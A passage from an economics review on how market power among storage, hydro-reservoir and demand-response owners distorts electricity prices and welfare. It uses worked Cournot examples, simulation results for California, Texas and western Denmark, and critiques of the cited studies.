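Strategic storage firms may need more capacity than welfare-maximising ones to cut price volatility by the same amount. Masoumzadeh, Nekouei and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Optimal Storage Allocation on Price Volatility in Electricity Markets*, model South Australia and neighbouring Victoria, which trade power, as a Cournot game in which generators and wind farms are also strategic. They calculate that cutting price volatility in South Australia by 80% would take at least 340 MWh of storage if the storage firms maximise welfare and at least 420 MWh, about 24% more, if they maximise profit.

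The comparison measures price volatility, not welfare, so it cannot be converted into a price of anarchy. In the two-hour market, extra capacity has no effect once a monopolist has all the storage it wants, so no amount would make up for its withholding. Here an extra 80 MWh was enough to make up for withholding, which suggests that the profit-seeking firms were still reaching their capacity limits at some of the critical times.

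Some markets set one price for a large zone or a whole country, rather than local prices, and deal with full lines afterwards. *Energy storage operation and electricity market design* (Bjørndal, Bjørndal and colleagues, 2023) compares these systems for a storage monopolist that bids first in the day-ahead market and then in the real-time balancing market. In its case study, some systems suit the storage owner better, while others keep total costs lower. Under a uniform price, the system operator still needs more power on the importing side of a full line, and the local battery may be one of the few sources able to supply it.

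Bjørndal and colleagues also point out that regulators have trouble comparing a storage operator's bids with its true costs, which consist mainly of the later sales it gives up. In a congested area, the price of those later sales may depend on the operator's own plans, which makes the comparison even harder.

A battery can also have local market power when it buys. If solar farms produce more at midday than the lines can carry away, the local price may fall close to zero, and a nearby battery may be the only large buyer. Buying more would raise the price of all the energy it buys, so the owner may leave part of the battery empty while solar power goes to waste. *Dynamic trading of electricity* finds that having to buy energy is a first-order concern for a storage operator, alongside market power, and notes that most models of dam management ignore the operator's effect on prices.

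## Hydro reservoirs and the role of demand elasticity

Rain and melting snow fill a hydro reservoir for free, so its operator decides only when to turn the water into electricity, whereas a battery owner also has to buy the energy it stores. Hydropower is the main source of electricity in several countries, including Norway, Brazil and New Zealand.

An owner that eventually uses all its water produces the same total output as a planner would. Any market power affects only the timing of production, because the owner moves water away from hours when extra output would cost it the most revenue.

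### Water at the wrong time

The basic model comes from *Water resource and power generation* (Crampes and Moreaux, 2001). It has two periods with known demand, a fixed stock of water, turbines that never limit output and no running costs. A planner releases water until the price is the same in both periods. A monopolist releases water until both periods have the same marginal revenue, which is the price of one more unit minus the income lost because selling it lowers the price of all the others.

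Suppose that 70 GWh of water is the only source of electricity. The price in dollars per MWh is 100 − q in the peak hour and 60 − q in the off-peak hour, where q is the amount released in GWh. The planner releases 55 GWh at the peak and 15 GWh off-peak, and the price is $45 in both hours. Releasing another GWh would lower the price by $1 in either hour, but a monopolist would lose that $1 per MWh on 55 GWh at the peak and on only 15 GWh off-peak. It therefore moves 10 GWh to the off-peak hour. It sells 45 GWh at $55 in the peak hour and 25 GWh at $35 in the off-peak hour, and its revenue rises from $3.15 million to $3.35 million.

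Each of n equal firms equalises its marginal revenue across periods, where marginal revenue is the price minus the firm's own sales. Adding up these conditions shows that n times the price difference equals the difference in total release. The demand curves make the price difference equal to 40 minus the difference in total release, so the price difference is 40/(n + 1).

| Who controls the water | Peak and off-peak release (GWh) | Peak and off-peak price ($/MWh) | Share of the value of timing lost |
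|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 45 and 25 | 55 and 35 | 25% |
| Three firms | 50 and 20 | 50 and 40 | 6.3% |
| Nine firms | 53 and 17 | 47 and 43 | 1% |
| Planner | 55 and 15 | 45 and 45 | 0% |

The last column compares each outcome with a river that has no dam and delivers 35 GWh in each hour. Good timing adds $400,000 to the value of that water, and the monopolist wastes $100,000 of that gain. The shares of the gain are the same as in the linear battery model, because moving water between hours is the same task as moving stored energy. The monopolist's waste is only about 2% of the total value consumers get from the electricity.

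### When a monopolist matches the planner

Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, found that a monopolist would sell a fixed stock of oil at the same rate as a competitive market if extraction cost nothing and demand had the same constant elasticity at all times. Elasticity is the percentage by which buyers reduce consumption when the price rises by 1%.

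With a constant elasticity ε, the price is A/q^(1/ε), where A can be larger in the peak hour. Revenue is then Aq^(1 − 1/ε), and differentiating it gives

marginal revenue = (1 − 1/ε) × price.

Marginal revenue is therefore the same fraction of price in both hours. When the monopolist equalises marginal revenue across the hours, it also equalises price, so it releases water exactly as the planner would. Stiglitz's oil owner compares income across years, so its prices rise at the rate of interest. Over a day, interest is negligible, so prices in the two hours are equal.

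Suppose that the elasticity is 2 and that buyers want four times as much electricity at the peak as off-peak at any given price. The planner releases 56 of the 70 GWh at the peak and 14 off-peak. If the price is $45, another GWh at the peak lowers it by about 40 cents, which costs the owner $22.50 on its 56 GWh. Another GWh off-peak lowers the price by about $1.61, which costs the same amount on 14 GWh, so the owner gains nothing by moving water between periods. The same is true if several firms own the water, even in unequal shares, as long as each releases four-fifths of its own stock at the peak.

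The monopolist does not use its market power, since raising the price in both hours would mean leaving water unsold. With a demand elasticity above one, selling less always reduces its revenue.

If demand elasticity differs between hours, a monopolist releases too little water in the hour when demand is less elastic. This is usually assumed to be the peak hour, but in theory peak demand can be more elastic, in which case the monopolist releases too much water at the peak.

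### How far the result carries over to electricity

Stiglitz's result requires an elasticity above one. Below that, a monopolist earns more by selling less, and the formula has no sensible solution. Households hardly respond to hourly prices, so the elasticity of their demand alone would be too low. But a dam owner faces residual demand, which is consumers' demand minus what other generators supply. Residual demand can be elastic even if no household reacts, because other power stations produce more when the price rises.

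Residual demand is unlikely to have the same elasticity all day. With fixed consumption and the straight supply line used earlier, residual demand is also a straight line, so the linear example applies. At the peak, other generators may be too close to their limits to respond much, which gives the reservoir owner more reason to hold water back. Tullock, in a reply also titled *Monopoly and the rate of extraction of exhaustible resources*, objected that economists usually assume constant elasticity for mathematical convenience and that the assumption never fits a real situation. A large market share does not by itself distort the timing of releases, so a regulator needs to know how the elasticity of residual demand differs between hours.

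Tullock also questioned the assumption that the owner sells in the second period whatever it doesn't sell in the first. The owner can instead spill water past the turbines. In the linear example, a monopolist never wants to sell more than 50 GWh at the peak and 30 off-peak, because its marginal revenue is negative beyond those amounts. If it has 120 GWh, it spills 40, and prices are $50 and $30. The planner would use all the water, and both prices would be $20. Three equal firms would also use all of it, but would still release too little at the peak.

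A low off-peak price does not rule out wasted water. In the linear example with 90 GWh, the monopolist spills 10 GWh and charges $30 off-peak, while the planner's price is $35. Crampes and Moreaux write that both of a monopolist's prices are above the planner's when it leaves water unused, but this example shows that isn't always so.

In the oil market, speculators provide another check. Stiglitz points out that if a monopolist sold too much early and too little later, traders could buy oil, store it and sell it when the price had risen. Electricity traders need batteries to do this. In the 70 GWh example, small price-taking battery owners would buy at $35 and sell at $55. It takes 20 GWh of batteries to equalise prices, even though the monopolist has moved only 10 GWh to the wrong hour, because for each GWh the batteries move to the peak, the monopolist moves half a GWh of water away from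 it. At that point, the dam releases the same amount in both hours.

### Why elasticity cannot rescue a battery

The owner of a battery with spare capacity withholds regardless of the elasticity of demand. If the battery loses no energy, the planner's outcome leaves no price spread and no income, so the owner always gains by moving slightly less energy. This argument requires only that trading more narrows the spread.

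Suppose the constant-elasticity market has the same two demand curves, but a river without a dam supplies 35 GWh in each hour and there is a large battery. Without the battery, the prices are about $57 and $28. The planner would move 21 GWh to the peak, so consumption would again be 56 and 14 GWh. A monopoly battery owner moves only about 11.5 GWh, which leaves prices of $49 and $35 and loses 23% of the storage value. A monopolist that owned the river's water and could store it behind a dam would cause no such loss.

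A dam owner sells every unit at the market price, so it still has a large income when prices are equal across periods, whereas a battery owner's entire income comes from the difference between prices. Pumped-hydro plants that buy the electricity to lift their water, as in Germany, earn their income as batteries do, even though they have reservoirs.

### Competing with thermal power stations

Most dams share a market with power stations that burn fuel. Crampes and Moreaux show that efficient use of the water equalises the marginal cost of thermal power across periods, because otherwise moving water from one period to the other would save fuel. They also solve the Cournot game in which one firm owns the dam and another owns the thermal station.

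A numerical example of their model uses the same linear demand curves and a dam that holds 52 GWh. The marginal cost of thermal power, in dollars per MWh, equals thermal output in GWh.

| Arrangement | Water released, peak and off-peak (GWh) | Thermal output, peak and off-peak (GWh) | Price, peak and off-peak ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 46 and 6 | 27 and 27 | 27 and 27 |
| Two firms that fix both quantities in advance | 34 and 18 | 22 and 14 | 44 and 28 |
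| Two firms that choose hour by hour, peak first | 32 and 20 | 22.7 and 13.3 | 45.3 and 26.7 |
| Two firms that choose hour by hour, peak last | 37.8 and 14.2 | 20.7 and 15.3 | 41.5 and 30.5 |
| One firm that owns both | 36 and 16 | 9.3 and 9.3 | 54.7 and 34.7 |

The order of the hours matters when the firms can't commit to a schedule. If the thermal firm sees the dam owner save water in the first hour, it expects the dam to sell more in the second hour and cuts its own output then. That makes the second hour more attractive to the dam owner. Crampes and Moreaux find that the dam owner therefore saves more water than it would if both firms had fixed their plans in advance. In the example, this extra saving improves the timing of water use when the peak comes last, as on a day with a midday solar surplus and an evening peak, but worsens it when the peak comes first.

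The last row of the table shows why water releases are a poor way to judge a market. A firm that owns both plants times its water better than two firms that fix their quantities in advance, and it keeps thermal output constant, as the planner does. But it produces so little thermal power that both prices are far higher.

Prices can also differ between periods without any abuse. Crampes and Moreaux also study a public monopoly that maximises welfare but must cover its fixed costs. It charges a larger percentage markup in periods when demand is less elastic.

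### From two periods to real river systems

James Bushnell's 2003 study of the western United States, *A Mixed Complementarity Model of Hydrothermal Electricity Competition*, modeled Cournot competition among firms that own both dams and thermal stations. He found that some firms could profit by moving considerably more water into off-peak hours than they would under perfect competition. This matches the linear example and suggests that actual residual demand was not close to Stiglitz's special case.

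Models of whole river systems are much harder to solve, because operators must plan months ahead without knowing how much rain will fall. Earlier studies with several strategic firms kept the problem manageable by allowing only a few time steps or rainfall scenarios. *Long-term Hydrothermal Bid-based Market Simulator* (Dias Garcia, Street and Veiga Pereira, 2024) includes many time steps and many scenarios, using data from Brazil. In the simulation, firms take turns optimising their bids until no firm's bids change. Firms choose prices as well as quantities, so this is not a Cournot model.

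Brazil's system operator calculates the value of stored water and schedules plants based on audited costs. Dias Garcia and colleagues simulate what could happen if the country let plant owners bid instead. They conclude that concentrated ownership creates market power and that forward contracts can reduce it.

Forward sales leave a dam owner, like any other producer, with less to lose from a low market price. In the linear example, suppose the monopolist with 120 GWh of water has sold 40 GWh in each hour under contract. It then releases all its water instead of spilling a third of it, but it releases 70 GWh at the peak and 50 off-peak, while the planner would release 80 and 40. Because the contract covers the same amount in each hour, it gives the owner no added reason to favour the peak. A contract for 80 GWh at the peak and 40 off-peak would produce the planner's outcome. Regulators who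 want to correct the timing of releases as well as prevent spilling need contracts whose volumes vary with demand.

### Firms that sell their customers' flexibility

Demand-response aggregators control equipment such as batteries, water heaters and car chargers in many homes or businesses, and trade the combined flexibility. An aggregator resembles a battery or a reservoir depending on the equipment it controls.

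*A Game-Theoretic Model of Demand Response Aggregator Competition for Selling Stored Energy* (Motalleb and Ghorbani, 2016) studies demand response that uses customers' batteries. Customers charge their batteries when electricity is cheap, and aggregators sell the stored energy when it is expensive. In a case study with data from Maui, Hawaii, two aggregators with 660 kW and 594 kW of household batteries compete to supply a third. Neither seller knows the other's costs. Each chooses whether to bid below, at or above its own marginal cost, so the game is not Cournot competition. Limits on the price and size of trades lowered the aggregators' profits but did not change their best bids.

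The model captures only part of a battery owner's market power. It treats the price of charging as given, and the buyer takes a fixed amount of power, so the sellers can't raise the price by jointly selling less. *Networked Stackelberg Competition in a Demand Response Market* (Motalleb, Siano and Ghorbani, 2019) comes closer to the Cournot approach by building on models in which firms choose quantities in several markets at once.

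An aggregator that charges cars is more like a reservoir in reverse, because it must buy a fixed total and decides only when. In the earlier market with a price of 10 + 2q, other customers use 20 GW off-peak and 40 GW at the peak. If the cars need 24 GWh, a planner would charge them with 22 GWh off-peak and 2 GWh at the peak, which levels total demand. A single large aggregator buys 17 and 7 GWh instead. It pays $104 per MWh at the peak, when the off-peak price is $84, because buying more off-peak would raise the price of everything it buys then. Relative to charging the cars evenly across the two periods, it achieves three-quarters of the planner's saving in generation cost.

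More competition helps here too. In the Cournot game of You and colleagues, the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices shrinks towards zero as the number of large buyers grows. In *Aggregation of demand-shifting resources in a 'smart' electricity network*, Tangerås (2025) ranks the possible owners of household flexibility. Several independent aggregators are the most efficient, followed by a local network operator that also acts as an aggregator, then a generator that does so. Even aggregation by a generator is better than having no market for this flexibility.

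## Simulations of California, Texas and Denmark

In the two-market model, a single storage owner wastes between 11% and 25% of storage value. Where a real market falls in that range depends on how quickly power stations can respond and how predictable demand is. Anunrojwong and colleagues estimated both factors from hourly data for 2024 and found losses of 15% in California and 21% in Texas. With five competing firms, the loss would be below 2% in either market. A simulation of western Denmark in 2030 also indicates that a few firms are enough to keep the loss small, but this evidence is much weaker.

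### Fitting the model to California and Texas

Anunrojwong and colleagues estimate how steeply the day-ahead and real-time prices rise with net demand, fitting the two slopes together. The day-ahead slope divided by the real-time slope gives the share of fast generators, which is 0.89 in California and 0.60 in Texas. An unexpected GW of net demand therefore moves the price 1.12 times as much as an expected one in California and 1.67 times as much in Texas. New York prices for 2018 implied a fast share of only about 0.47.

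These shares are estimated from prices rather than from a count of power stations, so anything else that steadies real-time prices, such as flexible imports, also raises the estimate.

The simulations use a multivariate normal distribution fitted to 24-hour profiles of net demand. It describes the average in each hour, the typical size of deviations from that average, and how deviations in different hours are correlated. The correlations matter because storage cannot smooth a deviation that lasts all day.

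In a September 2025 version, Anunrojwong and colleagues used a simpler model with one peak and one off-peak period, fitted to Los Angeles and Houston. The latest version covers all 24 hours and treats each market as a whole.

### Results for one to five firms

The fitted price of anarchy falls from 1.177 with one firm to 1.008 with five in California, and from 1.267 to 1.019 in Texas. The table's values for two, three and four firms follow from the model's formulas.

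| Firms | California: price of anarchy | California: storage value lost | Texas: price of anarchy | Texas: storage value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.177 | 15.0% | 1.267 | 21.1% |
| 2 | 1.047 | 4.5% | 1.091 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 1.021 | 2.0% | 1.046 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 1.012 | 1.2% | 1.028 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.008 | 0.8% | 1.019 | 1.9% |

Keeping the loss below 5% takes two equal firms in California, three in Texas, and four in the linear model with a single market. Adding the second firm recovers about 10 percentage points of storage value in California and 13 in Texas. As in the linear model, this is more than all later firms together could add.

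### Why Texas loses more

The figures below show the predictable and surprise parts of a single owner's loss, calculated from the fast share and the price of anarchy in each market.

| Single owner | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fast generators | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Planner's expected quantity withheld | 36% | 41% |
| Share of expected sales left until real time | 45% | 30% |
| Loss on predictable value | 13.8% | 19.0% |
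| Loss on surprise value | 25% | 25% |
| Share of storage value that comes from surprises | About 11% | About 34% |
| Overall loss | 15.0% | 21.1% |

Texas has fewer fast generators than California, so a single storage owner there has less use for the second market and withholds more. This owner delays sales less than the Californian owner but causes a larger welfare loss, so a regulator that watched only for delayed sales would wrongly be more concerned about California.

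Surprises, where the loss is always a quarter, also matter more in Texas. Smoothing them accounts for about a third of storage value there, compared with a ninth in California. Part of this difference again comes from the generators, since a surprise costs more to meet when few of them can respond. The rest comes from demand, because the random variation that storage can smooth is more than twice as large in Texas as in California, relative to the regular daily swing.

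The share of fast generators matters more than the demand pattern. If California kept its own demand pattern but had Texas's share of fast generators, a single owner would waste about 20% of storage value instead of 15%. If Texas kept its demand pattern but had California's share, the loss would fall from 21% to about 17%. More fast generators would therefore lower the cost of meeting surprises and reduce the damage from a large storage owner.

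### Fleet size and curved supply

The figures so far assume that the owner never runs out of capacity. Anunrojwong and colleagues also ran the model with limits on power and energy, for batteries that can discharge at full power for two or four hours. In Texas, once the fleet is large, the price of anarchy levels off at 1.242 for one firm and 1.015 for five. These values are slightly below those without limits and correspond to losses of 19.5% and 1.5%.

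As in the one-market model, smaller fleets lose less. The two-hour model with known demand, given each market's share of fast generators, shows how quickly the loss grows. If a single owner's fleet is smaller than the quantity it wants to move, it uses the whole fleet but still leaves the same share of its sales until real time, so the only waste comes from delay.

| Fleet size, as a share of what an unlimited planner would move | Loss with California's generators | Loss with Texas's generators |
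|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| 100% or more | 13.8% | 19.0% |

The losses in the last row are smaller than those in the full simulation because this calculation leaves out uncertainty. The pattern is still a reason for caution about data from a young market, because an owner that uses its whole fleet today could start withholding capacity after its next expansion.

Anunrojwong and colleagues also replaced the straight supply line with a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, which can follow the steep stretch at very high demand. Losses from a single owner were still moderate overall but much larger in the few hours close to a shortage. The test used only 2024 data, so its results may not apply to a year of extreme weather in which shortages supply much of storage's value.

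The weakest assumption is that each market has a single price. At noon on 27 May 2024, the basic real-time price in California was $4 per MWh, but congestion added as much as $120 in some areas. Anunrojwong and colleagues report that California's regulators approved a $7.3 billion plan for more transmission lines, noting that renewables split the market further. Where congested lines leave an area with only one storage owner, the one-firm row of the table for one to five firms is the closest match, even if dozens of firms operate elsewhere in the state.

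### A Danish market with only wind, sun and storage

Abate and colleagues ask how storage firms would compete if no power stations burned fuel. Ekholm and Virasjoki, in *Pricing and Competition with 100% Variable Renewable Energy and Storage*, study a similar market, in which only storage and price-sensitive demand balance the grid.

In the Danish model, buyers' bids set the price instead of the supply curve, because wind and solar farms cost almost nothing to run. Each hour has a stepped demand curve, in which each step is a block of electricity that buyers want at a certain price. Renewable output plus net storage sales goes to the highest bidders first, and the price is the bid on the last step reached. Storage sales lower the price by extending supply to lower bids.

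Abate and colleagues built the staircases, with 20 blocks an hour, from 2024 day-ahead bids in the western Danish price zone. They removed negative bids, reasoning that the causes of negative prices would largely disappear in a fully renewable system. They used a clustering method to pick a typical winter day and a typical summer day for the bids, and separately for wind and sunshine. They scaled the weather profiles to the capacity that the Danish Energy Agency projects for 2030: 4.9 GW of offshore wind, 4.8 GW of onshore wind and 5.3 GW of solar. They left out bioenergy, which the agency expects to supply about 13% of electricity, because operators can turn it up and down at will.

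The capacity projections cover all of Denmark, but the bids come only from its western zone. Unless the model corrects for this mismatch, it has too much renewable power relative to demand, which would make surpluses too common and shortages too rare.

Abate and colleagues size the storage fleet using the same two days. They track the running total of shortages and surpluses over the day, adjust the shortages for energy lost in storage, and make the fleet just large enough to cover the deepest cumulative shortage. In the two-firm case, the firms own one-third and two-thirds of the fleet. In the four-firm case, they own 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. By the Herfindahl index, those four firms are as concentrated as 3.3 equal ones, so the number of Danish firms slightly overstates competition compared with the same number of equal firms in California or Texas.

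Each firm knows the whole day's demand and weather in advance. For each hour, it chooses a charging or discharging level from a list, and it must end the day close to its starting charge. To look for an equilibrium, a computer first finds each firm's best schedule if its rivals do nothing. The firms then take turns choosing their best response to their rivals' latest schedules, until a set of schedules repeats.

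### Prices, unmet demand and curtailment

The table summarises the equilibrium results for three market structures. Curtailment is renewable output that nobody uses.

| Firms | Prices | Unmet demand | Curtailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peak of about €30 per MWh | Highest, mainly on summer evenings | Lowest |
| 2 | Peak of about €25 on both days | Lower, but still present in several hours | Higher |
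| 8 | Below €5 for most of the winter day, up to €25 on summer evenings | Almost none | Highest, mainly at midday in summer |

Storage is much more active with two firms than with one. On the winter day, a single owner charges during only three hours, while two firms charge during eight. Prices rise slightly in surplus hours because the firms buy more, and peak prices fall because they sell more, as the simpler Cournot models predict.

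In winter, total storage profit falls as more storage firms enter, because they share a limited opportunity to profit. In summer, competition raises the combined income of storage and renewable producers by bringing more surplus energy to buyers, although each storage firm earns much less than a monopolist would.

In this model, "unmet demand" includes every bid on the stepped demand curve that the market does not serve, even from buyers who would pay only a few euros, so it does not mean a blackout. When the price is €25 per MWh, the unserved buyers are willing to pay at most that much. Serving another 1,000 MWh of this demand would add at most €25,000 to welfare, so a large fall in unmet demand can be worth very little.

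The reported rise in curtailment is harder to accept. Abate and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more firms reduce shortages but waste more renewable energy. The model's energy balance rules this out over a full day, because renewable output is the same however many firms there are and storage must return close to its starting charge. To serve an extra 90 MWh in the evening, batteries that are 90% efficient must take in an extra 100 MWh at some other time. That energy has to come from curtailed output or from buyers the market would otherwise have served. A fall in unmet demand must therefore come with an even larger fall in curtailment, apart from small differences in the batteries' final charge. In the planner's solution, both quantities fall when storage enters the market. The rise in curtailment in equilibrium suggests an error in the simulation or in how the plots present it.

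### Do three firms match the planner?

Abate and colleagues conclude that with three firms, prices, welfare and storage use are almost indistinguishable from the planner's outcome. They put the efficiency loss at under 1% of total welfare, compared with a "material" loss under a monopoly.

The 1% figure is not informative, because storage adds far less than 1% to total welfare in this model. Total welfare without storage is about €500 million on the summer day and €810 million on the winter day. These sums are large because they include consumers' benefit from the electricity they value most, for which some bid up to €4,000 per MWh. Storage adds only about €180,000 to €220,000 in summer and €60,000 to €80,000 in winter, even if a planner runs a fleet of the best size.

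| | Summer day | Winter day |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare without storage | €500 million | €810 million |
| 1% of total welfare | €5 million | €8.1 million |
| Most that storage adds under a planner | About €0.2 million | About €0.07 million |
| Storage value as a share of total welfare | 0.04% | 0.01% |

Removing all storage would reduce total welfare by about 0.04% in summer and 0.01% in winter. Three firms could therefore eliminate the entire benefit of storage and still pass the test. A monopolist would also pass, unless it made the market much worse than having no storage.

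The plots of welfare by number of firms do not show how strategic behaviour affects welfare, because a planner runs the whole fleet however many owners it is divided among. Welfare barely changes with the number of owners, as expected, because the planner runs each battery the same way whoever owns it. Abate and colleagues say that changing the number of owners adds no strategic behaviour here.

The 2025 version gives detailed equilibrium results only for one, two and eight firms. The only equilibrium plots that cover the whole range from one firm to eight show unmet demand and curtailment. They fit poorly with the claim that three firms use storage almost exactly as the planner would, because unmet demand improves most when there are four to six firms. If the claim were right, firms entering after the third would have little left to improve.

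The published profits allow a rough estimate of the loss with two firms, on the measure used for California and Texas. Together they earn about €115,000 on the summer day and €55,000 on the winter day. Storage firms add at least as much welfare as they earn in combined profit, so two firms deliver at least half of the planner's largest possible gain in summer and at least two-thirds in winter. Their loss could be anywhere from close to zero to 48% of storage value in summer and 31% in winter. That range is too wide to confirm or reject a loss like the 8% in Texas.

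### Doubts about the equilibrium

The objective that Abate and colleagues print for each firm multiplies the price by all the electricity sold in the market, including other firms' sales and all wind and solar power, and subtracts only the firm's own operating costs. This is not the firm's profit, which they define correctly elsewhere in the paper as the price times what the firm itself sells, minus what it pays to charge.

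The difference would change the results. Suppose the market serves 3,000 MWh at €30, of which one firm supplies 300, and each further MWh lowers the price by 2 cents. If the firm sells one more MWh from its battery, it earns €30 and loses €6 on its other sales, so it should sell. Total market revenue, however, would fall by €30, because the lower price costs €60 across all 3,000 MWh. A firm that followed the printed formula would withhold as if it owned every wind farm in Denmark, and adding rivals with the same objective would do little to reduce the withholding.

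Simulated prices fall and storage becomes more active as firms enter, which suggests that the code used the correct definition. But according to the paper, the simulations solve the version of the problem with the incorrect formula, so determining which was used would require checking the code.

A second difficulty is that the game can have more than one equilibrium. In the 2025 version, Abate and colleagues reported that every run they tried ended at the same point within ten rounds. In their 2026 revision, they report several equilibria for two firms on the summer day, and which one the search reaches depends on where it starts.

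The staircase shape of demand makes this likely. In one evening hour, for example, storage could sell up to 100 MWh at €80, but any larger total would bring the price down to €30. Two firms each have 100 MWh of stored energy that they have already paid for.

- If each sells 50 MWh, the price is €80 and each earns €4,000. Selling everything would bring a firm only €3,000, so neither changes its plan.
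- If each sells 100 MWh, the price is €30 and each earns €3,000. Neither can bring back the €80 price unless it sells nothing at all, so again neither changes its plan.

Each firm sells 50 MWh in the first outcome and its full 100 MWh in the second, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The search for an equilibrium stays at the first if it starts with both firms selling 50 MWh. If each firm initially assumes its rival is idle, it plans to sell all 100 MWh, which leads the search to the second.

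Adding firms doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If ten firms each have 20 MWh and sell 10, each earns €800, while selling all 20 would earn only €600. With linear demand, entry always reduces withholding, because a firm that sells slightly more lowers the price only slightly. When the demand curve has a few large steps, one more MWh can lower the price by €50, and firms of any size may prefer to stop at the edge of a step. The finding that three firms are enough may therefore depend on the number of steps in the demand curve and on where the search began, as well as on conditions in Denmark.

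The two-firm results also depart from the simple models. In the linear model, two firms trade equal amounts whatever their size, as long as no capacity limit binds. In the Danish simulations, the firm with a third of the storage makes 36% of the sales on the summer day but only 22% on the winter day, when it uses a smaller share of its capacity than the larger firm does. This pattern would be odd in the linear model, but it can easily arise where many ways of dividing the same total between the firms are stable.

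The stopping rule is a smaller problem. The search ends when any earlier set of schedules recurs, which happens at an equilibrium but would also happen if the firms were cycling through several sets. Abate and colleagues argue that an equilibrium must exist because each firm has a finite number of schedules. But Nash's theorem guarantees one only if firms can choose among schedules at random, and this search looks only for fixed schedules.

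### How much storage is enough

Abate and colleagues also find that welfare rises quickly until the storage fleet reaches 1.0 to 1.5 times the benchmark size, and hardly rises beyond 2.0 to 2.5 times. They calculated this with a social planner in control, so the result does not show how fleet size affects market power.

The threshold follows largely from how Abate and colleagues defined the benchmark. They sized the fleet to store enough energy to cover the shortages of one typical day, then tested it on that same day, so a fleet of about that size should be nearly sufficient. The threshold would probably be higher in a model that included a windless week, because storage would need to hold energy for several days. They describe the threshold as "scenario-calibrated" and list longer periods among the extensions they would like to make.

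In their other tests, they kept the fleet at 1.8 times the benchmark and varied battery efficiency from 70% to 95% and operating costs from zero to €2 per MWh. Total welfare again stayed almost flat, even though higher operating costs raised prices by €2 to €5 per MWh in summer and €5 to €7 in winter, and increased both unmet demand and curtailment. Withholding is therefore also unlikely to show up in total welfare.

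### The three markets side by side

| | California | Texas | Western Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year and supply | 2024, mixed generation | 2024, mixed generation | 2030, wind and solar only |
| What firms know | Forecasts, with surprises | Forecasts, with surprises | Everything in advance |
| Division of the fleet | Equal | Equal | Unequal |
| Measure of loss | Share of storage value | Share of storage value | Share of total welfare |
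| Loss with one firm | 15.0% | 21.1% | "Material", without a comparable figure |
| Loss with two firms | 4.5% | 8.3% | At most 48% (summer) or 31% (winter) of storage value, inferred from profits |
| Loss with three firms | 2.0% | 4.4% | Under 1% |
| Firms needed to keep the loss below 5% of storage value | 2 | 3 | Unknown |

The last figure in the three-firm row is the smallest, but it is not directly comparable with the others because it alone is measured against total welfare. The loss in Texas with one firm might also be tiny on that measure. In the Danish study, a second firm makes storage more active and lowers peak prices, which supports the general direction of the theory but does not independently confirm that three firms are enough.

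### When the price reaches the cap whoever owns the storage

In the 2030 simulations, prices stay around €30 or lower because renewable output covers all the most valuable demand. To see what storage firms do in a shortage, Abate and colleagues replaced the projected output with actual wind and solar output from 2024. They chose one summer day and one winter day, each with several hours when renewables and every battery at full power together could not serve all the buyers willing to pay the €4,000 cap.

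When demand exceeds supply even with every battery discharging at full power, the price reaches the cap no matter who owns the batteries. Suppose buyers will pay €4,000 per MWh for the first 3,000 MWh and only €80 for more. If renewables supply 2,000 MWh and the batteries can add at most 600, supply falls 400 MWh short. A monopolist can't raise the price above the cap by withholding, so it sells as much as a planner would, at the same price. Ending the shortage would require more generating or discharging power, or lower demand.

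Shortages can end abruptly. On the simulated winter day, the price is at the cap in hour 20, falls to about €1,000 in the next hour and is in the tens or low hundreds of euros after that.

Abate and colleagues conclude that ownership mainly affects who discharges and when, not whether a shortage occurs. But they selected hours in which no owner could prevent a shortage, so their test could hardly have shown an effect on whether one occurs. They also compare a single owner on the summer day with two owners on the winter day, so any effect of ownership is mixed up with the effect of the season.

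Ownership matters most when the fleet is just large enough to end the shortage. If renewables supplied 2,500 MWh instead of 2,000, a planner would sell all 600 MWh from storage and bring the price down to €80 per MWh. A monopolist would sell only 500 MWh, keep the price at €4,000 per MWh and earn €2 million instead of €48,000. The 100 MWh it holds back is worth at most €8,000 to the buyers who go without, so the welfare loss is small. But consumers pay €12 million for that hour's electricity instead of €248,000.

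## When strategic storage is worse than no storage

In the California and Texas simulations, a monopoly storage owner wastes about a fifth of storage value or less, and generation still costs less than it would without storage. Strategic storage adds less to welfare than it could, but it cannot reduce welfare when generators are competitive and sell at marginal cost. Storage then adds at least as much to welfare as its owner earns, and an owner that cannot make a profit leaves it idle.

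Sioshansi's *When Energy Storage Reduces Social Welfare* proves that this guarantee also holds when consumers respond to prices. But the guarantee requires prices that match marginal cost and a storage owner that earns money only by trading energy. Strategic generators push prices above marginal cost, and some financial contracts pay the owner when power lines reach capacity. Either can leave society worse off with storage than without it.

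### Markups that make wasteful trades profitable

In Sioshansi's model, an independent storage firm trades between an off-peak hour and a peak hour. Identical generators play a Cournot game in each hour, given the amount storage buys or sells. The storage firm either takes prices as given or anticipates how its trades will change them, including through generators' responses.

Suppose a single generator can produce any amount at $40 per MWh. Consumers will pay 80 − q dollars per MWh off-peak and 120 − q at the peak, where q is consumption in GWh. The generator charges $60 off-peak and $80 at the peak. Storage returns 80% of the energy it takes in, so a firm that sells 1 MWh at the peak must first buy 1.25 MWh off-peak for $75, which leaves it a profit of $5.

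The same trade leaves society $2.50 worse off. Off-peak, the generator produces half of the extra 1.25 MWh, and consumers give up the other half, worth $37.50 to them, because the price rises. At the peak, the generator cuts output by 0.5 MWh and consumers get an extra 0.5 MWh, worth $40 to them. The generator produces 0.125 MWh more in total, which costs $5.

| | Strategic storage | Price-taking storage |
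|---|---|---|
| Energy sold at the peak (GWh) | 1.95 | 3.90 |
| Off-peak and peak price ($/MWh) | 61.2 and 79.0 | 62.4 and 78.0 |
| Change in consumers' surplus | +$16,000 | +$34,000 |
| Change in generator's profit | −$27,000 | −$49,000 |
| Storage profit | $5,000 | $0 |
| Change in welfare | −$6,000 | −$15,000 |

If generators were competitive, the price would be $40 in both hours and nobody would run the storage. The spread exists only because the generator's markup is higher at the peak. Storage profits by taking over some of the generator's highest-margin sales, and wastes energy in the process.

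Rearranging Sioshansi's formulas gives the change in welfare from the first MWh that storage sells:

(p₂ − ηp₁) − r(m₂ − ηm₁).

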